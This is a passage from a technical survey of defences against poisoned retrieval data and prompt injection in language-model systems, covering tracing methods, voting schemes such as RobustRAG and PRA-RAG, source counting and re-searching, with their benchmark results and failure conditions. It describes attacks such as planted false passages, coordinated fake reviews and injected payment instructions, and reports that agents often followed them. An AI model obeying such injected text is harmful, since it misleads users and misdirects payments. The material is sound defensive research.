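On a benchmark of seven attacks, the text PromptLocate marked scored 0.94 to 0.98 for similarity to the injected prompt, where 1 is a perfect match in wording. Eight adaptive attacks, each designed to disrupt one of its steps, lowered the score only to between 0.86 and 0.96. The search took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor. These figures apply only when the operator already knows the data is contaminated. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if the operator relies on a detector for this,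 an attacker who evades the detector also escapes the search. PromptLocate looks for instructions, so it also wouldn't find the passage with the 12-week figure.

#### Needle-in-RAG

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a method that starts from the wrong answer and can trace corrupted evidence. The method needs a report that the reply was wrong, permission to rerun the model with parts of the prompt masked, and a log of the question, the retrieved passages, the exact prompt and the reply. It doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it works with commercial models.

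For the parental leave answer, the method finds the highest-ranked passage that contains "12 weeks", masks those words and runs the model again. If the new answer no longer contains "12 weeks", the search ends. Otherwise, the method masks whole passages one at a time to find the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It does the same with the sentences in that passage, then with phrases, and finally halves the best phrase until it can't shorten it further. To limit computation, it tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases. If the wrong answer persists, the method keeps the first mask in place and starts another round, up to three in all.

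Cui and Liu tested the method with five attacks and six models. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the method marks exactly the malicious characters and falls when it marks harmless ones or misses malicious ones. Averaged over the models, the score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. Earlier tracing methods that mark whole passages scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions and 0.34 on MS MARCO.

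That comparison reflects the scoring more than the quality of the earlier methods. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes the entire passage, yet about 93% of the characters marked by whole-passage methods on Natural Questions were counted as wrong. The benchmark therefore seems to treat only a short span as malicious, probably the false answer. Needle-in-RAG looks for the words of the wrong answer, which gives it an advantage on this measure. An operator can delete a poisoned passage without locating a span inside it, but understanding the attack requires finding the text that changed the model's answer. In a CorruptRAG text, that may be the claim that older sources are outdated.

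The results also leave out wrong answers that don't match a planted claim in any retrieved passage. On MS MARCO, five of the six models gave such answers for 25% to 48% of the questions. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, mostly declined to answer.

#### What the wrong answer adds

After a complaint, the operator only has to find which of five passages led to "12 weeks". Before the complaint, a detector would have had to check 2 million passages for any false claim. If one of the five is poisoned, the base rate is 20%, much higher than in the full collection. The hypothetical detector that catches 90% of poisoned segments and flags 1% of clean ones would then be right about 96% of the time when it raises a flag, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example.

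Once the model has given a wrong answer, the operator can also remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. This test works however fluent the passage is. A detector that screens passages in advance can't use it, because the question and the wrong answer aren't known yet.

Knowing the model's output isn't always enough to find the malicious segment. Jia and colleagues compared PromptLocate with older methods that score each piece of text by how much it contributed to the model's response. On the benchmark where PromptLocate scored at least 0.94, these methods scored between 0.21 and 0.78, even though they had access to the model's probabilities and PromptLocate didn't. One reason was that it was hard to choose a threshold that separates injected from clean text. Another was that an injected prompt can spoil the answer without the model carrying out the injected task, and the response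 then doesn't show which piece was injected. Needle-in-RAG avoids much of this difficulty by tracing only answers whose text appears in a retrieved passage.

A review summary is harder to trace than a short answer. If the summary is just more negative than it should be, the operator has no phrase to search for and would have to remove reviews one at a time, judging whether the tone improves. Several coordinated reviews would make this harder, because removing one leaves the others in place. By default, Needle-in-RAG masks one span per round for three rounds, so it might not remove the influence of all six reviews in a coordinated group of six.

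Removing a passage and rerunning the model shows that the passage influenced the answer, but not that the passage is false. If somebody reported "20 weeks" as a mistake, the same test would also flag the true passage about 20 weeks. Cui and Liu assume that users report errors honestly, and they exclude malicious reports from their threat model. In an open system, a rival could report correct answers as errors to get accurate sources removed, so the operator still has to check the traced passage against a source outside the prompt before deleting it.

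## What a defender gains when most sources are honest

If most reviewers are honest, the shop may not need a detector that can recognise the rival's review among 99 others. It could run the model on different parts of the data and keep the answer that most runs give, so that a single review has little influence wherever it is.

This advantage is lost when the software puts all 100 reviews in one prompt and takes one response, as is usual. The poisoned review is then always present, and nothing limits how much one segment can affect the result. To benefit from an honest majority, the software has to run the model on data that doesn't include the poison, then combine the responses so that a corrupted one can't determine the final result.

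### Leaving segments out

The simplest defence removes one random segment, generates a response from the rest, and repeats this many times. In a test on the Amazon reviews with 50 runs per prompt, the ObliInjection attack succeeded in most runs in 99.3% of trials, averaged over seven models. Without the defence, it succeeded in 99.0%.

The defence fails because each run has only a 1% chance of removing the poisoned review, so almost every run still contains it. The vote may even help the attacker slightly, since the other runs outvote the occasional one in which the hijacking fails.

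The software therefore has to leave out most of the segments. If it picks a random subset of *m* segments from *n*, and *b* of the *n* are poisoned, the chance that the subset contains no poison is

P(clean) = C(*n* − *b*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. Ten passages have 120 subsets of three. If one passage is poisoned, 84 of these subsets are clean, or 70%. If two are poisoned, 56 are clean, or 47%.

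In the worst case, every subset with a poisoned passage gives the attacker's answer. Adding runs then makes the vote safer if one passage is poisoned, because most runs are still clean, but less safe if two are, because most runs are corrupted.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) used this method to protect an agent's stored memories. The system retrieved 20 memories, one of them poisoned, and ran the model five times, each time on a random set of five memories. Each set had a 75% chance of being clean, so the chance that most runs contained the poison was at most 10.4%. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, down from at least 93% without the defence. With only 11 memories retrieved, the bound rose to 41.5% and the measured success rate to 37.8%.

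The software also needs a sensible way to count answers. Honest responses might read "20 weeks", "twenty weeks" and "Staff get 20 weeks", while two corrupted ones both read "12 weeks". A program that compares exact wording would pick "12 weeks", because it gets two votes and each honest wording gets only one. Sharma calls this the *Consistent Minority Effect* and avoids it by having a language model label each response as correct, malicious or neither. But a judge that could do this reliably for new questions would make the vote unnecessary. In practice, the judge would probably have to group the responses by meaning instead.

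Smaller subsets also leave out useful evidence. If five of ten passages contain the answer, a random set of three misses all of them 8% of the time. If only two do, it misses both 47% of the time.

### RobustRAG: one passage at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which by default runs the model on each passage separately. With ten passages, the model answers the question ten times and may reply "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only the response generated from it, whether the passage contains a lie or an instruction. It also can't discredit the other passages, as the texts in CorruptRAG and DenialRAG are meant to do, because the model doesn't see them together.

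RobustRAG has two ways to combine the responses. *Keyword aggregation* extracts words and short phrases from each response and counts how many responses contain each one. Repeating a phrase within one response doesn't raise its count. The software then drops every phrase whose count is below

μ = min(α × *number of responses that gave an answer*, β)

and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining phrases, without any passages. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. Suppose five passages lead to "20 weeks", one to "12 weeks" and four to "I don't know". Six responses gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.2. "20 weeks" has a count of 5 and stays, while "12 weeks" has a count of 1 and goes.

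*Decoding aggregation* combines the runs one token at a time. For each passage separately, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds these probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any total. If "20" has a total of 5.5 from the honest passages and "12" has 0.3, a single poisoned passage can raise "12" to at most 1.3, and the software still picks "20". For longer texts, the software picks the top token only if it leads by a minimum margin, and otherwise uses the token that the model would choose without any passages. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, whereas keyword aggregation works with any model.

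#### What the certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on RobustRAG's performance on a given test question. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence, and puts up to *k*′ passages of any content in any position among the *k* retrieved.

Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages used to answer a multiple-choice question. The nine honest passages give six votes to answer A and two to answer B, with one abstention. One extra vote for B can't change the winner, so the answer is certain to be A. In general, the lead must be larger than *k*′.

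For keyword aggregation, the proof sorts the phrases from the honest responses into those the software will always keep, those it will always drop, and those the attacker can cause to be kept or dropped. It then generates the final answer for every possible combination of kept phrases and takes the worst. If there are too many combinations to check, the question counts as unprotected.

A *certified accuracy* of 38% means that for 38% of the test questions, every one of these possible answers is correct. The calculation requires the clean passages and the correct answer, which an operator doesn't have for a live question. So the certificate measures performance on a test set, and an employee can't use it to check whether the answer she just received is safe.

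#### Results and cost

The tests used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, ten passages from Google Search and one poisoned passage. On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered 69% of questions correctly with no defence and no attack. With keyword aggregation, it answered 71% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Across both short-answer datasets, the two 7-billion-parameter models and both methods, certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 38%. For multiple-choice questions, where the software can simply count votes, certified accuracy was 69% to 71%.

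The table shows how often actual attacks succeeded.

| Model and dataset | Attack | No defence | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| | False passage | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Instruction | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| | False passage | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | Instruction | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| | False passage | 76% | 11% | 3% |
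| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Instruction | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| | False passage | 38% | 9% | 5% |

Under both attacks, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, far above the certified 38%. The certificate has to allow for the most damaging text anyone could write, and these attacks were much less damaging.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Ten short prompts take less than ten times as long as one long prompt because each contains only one passage. Putting three passages in each prompt restored the accuracy that Mistral-7B lost on RealtimeQA with decoding aggregation, but it lowered the certified accuracy, because a poisoned passage corrupts the response for its whole group.

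### Only passages with an answer count

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten passages about parental leave, and two are poisoned to say that leave lasts 12 weeks when the correct figure is 20. If five of the eight honest passages give the correct figure, it wins a simple vote by five to two. If only two give it, and the other six describe how to apply or which forms to fill in, the vote is tied even though 80% of the passages are still honest.

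We therefore can't tell from the attacker's segment share whether a vote will work. We have to compare the number of poisoned passages with the number of honest ones that address the question. Xiang and colleagues state that robustness is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. This condition may be hard to meet, since Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than three of five passages were relevant for most of their questions.

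Under RobustRAG's default settings for short answers, a simple majority of honest passages isn't enough to filter out a poisoned phrase. If four honest responses and one corrupted response give an answer, the threshold is 0.2 × 5, or 1, so a phrase that appears only in the corrupted response survives. With ten passages the threshold can't exceed 2, so two poisoned passages that agree always get their phrase through. The model's prompt then lists both "12 weeks" and "20 weeks", in alphabetical order and without their counts, and the model's answer depends on which one it selects.

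If the operator raises α to 0.4, the threshold in the five-to-two case becomes 2.8, which removes the false answer. But a higher threshold also removes more correct phrases, especially when honest passages word the answer differently. In the two-to-two case, no threshold can remove one answer and keep the other.

Retrieving more passages can help if the extra ones contain the answer. In the RobustRAG tests, accuracy and certified robustness rose with the number of passages, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages usually add less relevant information.

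### PRA-RAG and other ways to find the majority

Running the model on every passage takes time. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the majority among the passages' embedding vectors before the model answers. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It joins each set's three vectors into one long vector, then finds the set whose long vector is the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of all the long vectors. The model then receives a weighted average of that set's three original vectors.

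The guarantee requires more than half of the sets to be free of poison. With *K* passages, sets of *n* and ε poisoned texts, this condition is

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ × C(*K*, *n*)

With eight passages and sets of three, one poisoned text leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, which is still a majority. A second reduces the number of clean sets to 20, which is too few. With 12 passages, the limit is two poisoned texts. For sets of three, the method can tolerate poison in roughly a fifth of the passages, far less than the half that the word "majority" suggests.

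Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG and RobustRAG's keyword method under the PoisonedRAG attack. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of correct answers under attack.

| Model and dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 46% / 26% | 9% / 66% | 1% / 62% |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 18% / 33% | 12% / 66% | 1% / 63% |
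| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 48% / 17% | 24% / 56% | 3% / 37% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 45% / 31% | 8% / 40% | 1% / 49% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 33% / 35% | 7% / 40% | 1% / 68% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 43% / 23% | 10% / 31% | 0% / 49% |

PRA-RAG let fewer attacks through in every row, but with Mistral-7B it also gave fewer correct answers than RobustRAG, particularly on HotpotQA. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 20% of eight passages, which is 1.6 passages. If some questions had two poisoned passages, those results fall outside the guarantee.

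The guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far the combined vector can move but doesn't directly limit the answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under the PoisonedRAG attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. In the RAGShield example, editing one figure in a genuine tax document moved the document's vector by less than 3 degrees, so a limit of 70 degrees can't rule out a change from 20 weeks to 12. The step that ties the centre of the ball to the clean passages also assumes that clean and poisoned passages are clearly separated, although Tan and colleagues write that their method doesn't need this.

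Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for outliers in a different set of vectors. They run a separate model on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and measure how much each passage changes the model's internal state. Their proof assumes that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned and that poisoned passages change the internal state differently from honest ones. They acknowledge that the second assumption needn't hold for every false document.

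*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions between answers instead of distances between vectors. The main model answers from each passage separately, a second model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction, and the software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict. The main model then reads that set together. Long answers lose less quality than under keyword aggregation, because the model still has the full text of the remaining passages.

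If the contradiction model never made mistakes, this method would find exactly the honest passages whenever they were a majority and every poisoned answer contradicted every honest one. With realistic errors, the proof applies only when at most one passage in five is poisoned, and the method's probability of success approaches 1 only for large numbers of passages. The contradiction model was right about 91% of the time on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones.

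A passage about application forms may contradict neither "20 weeks" nor "12 weeks", so the two-to-two case can end in a tie here as well. Shen and colleagues break ties in favour of higher-ranked passages, arguing that web search engines have had decades of practice at keeping manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because an attacker can manipulate it. Each position seems reasonable for some systems. In a company collection that ranks passages only by similarity to the question, the attacker's passage may well rank first, since he wrote it to match the question.

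### Counting sources instead of segments

All of these methods can fail if one attacker writes most of the relevant passages. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that counts independent parties rather than documents. The method was designed for agents that take actions such as paying invoices, but the counting applies more widely.

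For each document, the method lists every party that could remove or change its claim. The number of independent sources is the size of the smallest group of parties that together affect every document, called a *minimum hitting set*. Suppose five of six articles about a news event rewrite the same agency report, and the sixth is based on its outlet's own reporting. Each of the five depends on its outlet and the agency, while the sixth depends only on its outlet. An attacker could control all six articles by corrupting the agency and the sixth outlet, but not by corrupting any single party, so the six articles count as two independent sources.

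The method then checks which answers are possible if the attacker has corrupted at most *k* independent sources. Suppose *k* is 1 and two of three sources give 20 weeks while the third gives 12. One corrupted source could explain the answer of 12 but not both answers of 20, so the method accepts 20. If there are only two sources and they disagree, either could be corrupted, so the method gives no answer. Pandey and colleagues prove that any method that is never wrong under this assumption must abstain in this case.

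A system needs more than 2*k* independent sources to guarantee that it recovers the right answer when *k* of them are corrupted, so it needs at least three if the attacker controls one and five if the attacker controls two. With fewer sources, it can still be safe, but the attacker can force it to abstain. If there is only one source, the system needs a trusted record that the attacker can't alter, such as a list of approved bank accounts.

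Real evidence often falls short of this. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and found that about 15% had three or more separate issuing authorities, while roughly three quarters had only one. Even these figures may overstate independence, since authorities can share information upstream. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but none actually did, because two of the three records depended on GitHub in every case.

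They also tested the method on simulated payments with five current models. Each payment had five supporting documents, and in 54 of 80 cases one of them contained a malicious instruction. Four of the five models followed the instruction, and ordinary agents using them made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. With the method, no model made the wrong payment in any of the 54 attacks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the model.

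The method needs reliable information about who controls each document. A bank or a government agency can sign its records, but reviews and forum posts rarely come with proof that their authors are unconnected. An operator might count the 13 posts that the Fudan team bought from one vendor as 13 separate sources. A shop can use payment and delivery records to link some accounts to the same buyer, though probably not those of a careful attacker.

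### Searching again when the pages agree

Counting can't recover an answer that isn't in the retrieved passages. If five coordinated pages all give 12 weeks and the official policy wasn't retrieved, every method of counting will give either the wrong answer or none.

*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) lets the system search again before it answers. The model lists the possible answers, identifies a fact that would distinguish between them, and searches for evidence of that fact. It can make two searches of three documents each. Before releasing an answer, the software checks that the cited pages include either an official final record that gives the answer directly, or an official intermediate record and the final record it points to. Otherwise, the system outputs that the answer can't be determined.

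The test used 48 fictional cases about where archives stored items, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that supported the same false answer, while the official record was elsewhere in the collection. In half the cases, the first record only named an archive or a rule, and the system had to use that name in its second search.

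| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary extra searches | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| RobustRAG, no extra search | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| TrustRAG, no extra search | 0 | 24 | 24 |

RobustRAG's proof doesn't cover cases where the attacker holds most of the relevant passages, so the 48 wrong answers don't contradict the proof. They show how badly a vote can fail when its main assumption is false. TrustRAG, which filters out passages with unusual embeddings, at least declined to answer in half of the cases.

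Much of the benefit came from searching again. Ordinary extra searches and Socrates-RAG both solved all 24 of the simpler cases. Of the 24 harder cases, ordinary extra searches solved 14 and Socrates-RAG solved 21. Socrates-RAG's more structured searches took about 60% longer and nearly doubled the text the model generated.

The test favoured both kinds of search because every case had an official record that the system could find. Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the method, for instance by forging an official record. The final check uses only the text of the documents, so a good forgery might pass. A company could reduce this risk by accepting official records only from a part of its collection that few people can edit.

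### Tasks that don't reduce to a vote

Voting is easiest when several segments independently answer the same question and the answer is short. Many multi-source prompts aren't like this.

The answer to a multi-step question is spread over several passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a model that reads them separately can't tell where the film's director was born, and may reply "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simple steps. Each step would then need its own honest majority. In Tan and colleagues' tests, keyword aggregation was least effective against attacks on HotpotQA for both models, though it didn't reduce Mistral-7B's accuracy on that dataset when there was no attack.

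Longer texts lose detail when software breaks them into keywords. Xiang and colleagues tested this with short biographies, which another model scored from 0 to 100. Without an attack, Mistral-7B scored 78.4 with no defence, 64.8 with keyword aggregation and 71.2 with the better version of decoding aggregation. Both methods cut the attacks' success rate from at least 86% to zero, so the lower quality may be acceptable for some uses. But a biography consists mostly of facts that several sources repeat, which isn't true of a set of reviews.

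In a review summary, customers can disagree without any of them being wrong. If 99 people don't mention the handle and one says it melted, a vote on the summary's content removes the complaint, even if it is genuine. The shop could instead have the model read each review separately and fill in a fixed form with a rating and a list of possible faults. Ordinary software would then add up the results. The rival could change only one form, and shoppers would see that 1 reviewer in 100 reported a melted handle. The summary would lose anything that didn't fit the form, and the shop would have to run the model 100 times per product.

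Summarising the reviews in ten groups of ten would take less compute, and a poisoned review could spoil only one group's summary. But the shop then has to combine the ten summaries into one. If it pastes them into another prompt, a corrupted summary becomes a poisoned segment that makes up 10% of the segments in that prompt, whereas the poisoned review was only 1% of the reviews.

Counting sources that agree helps even less in tool selection. Each developer describes a different tool, so the honest descriptions don't contradict a false claim that one tool is the fastest or most accurate. An operator could ask the model about each tool separately, which would keep instructions in one description from affecting how the model judges the others. But to check the claim, the operator would have to test the tool or get information from someone other than its developer.
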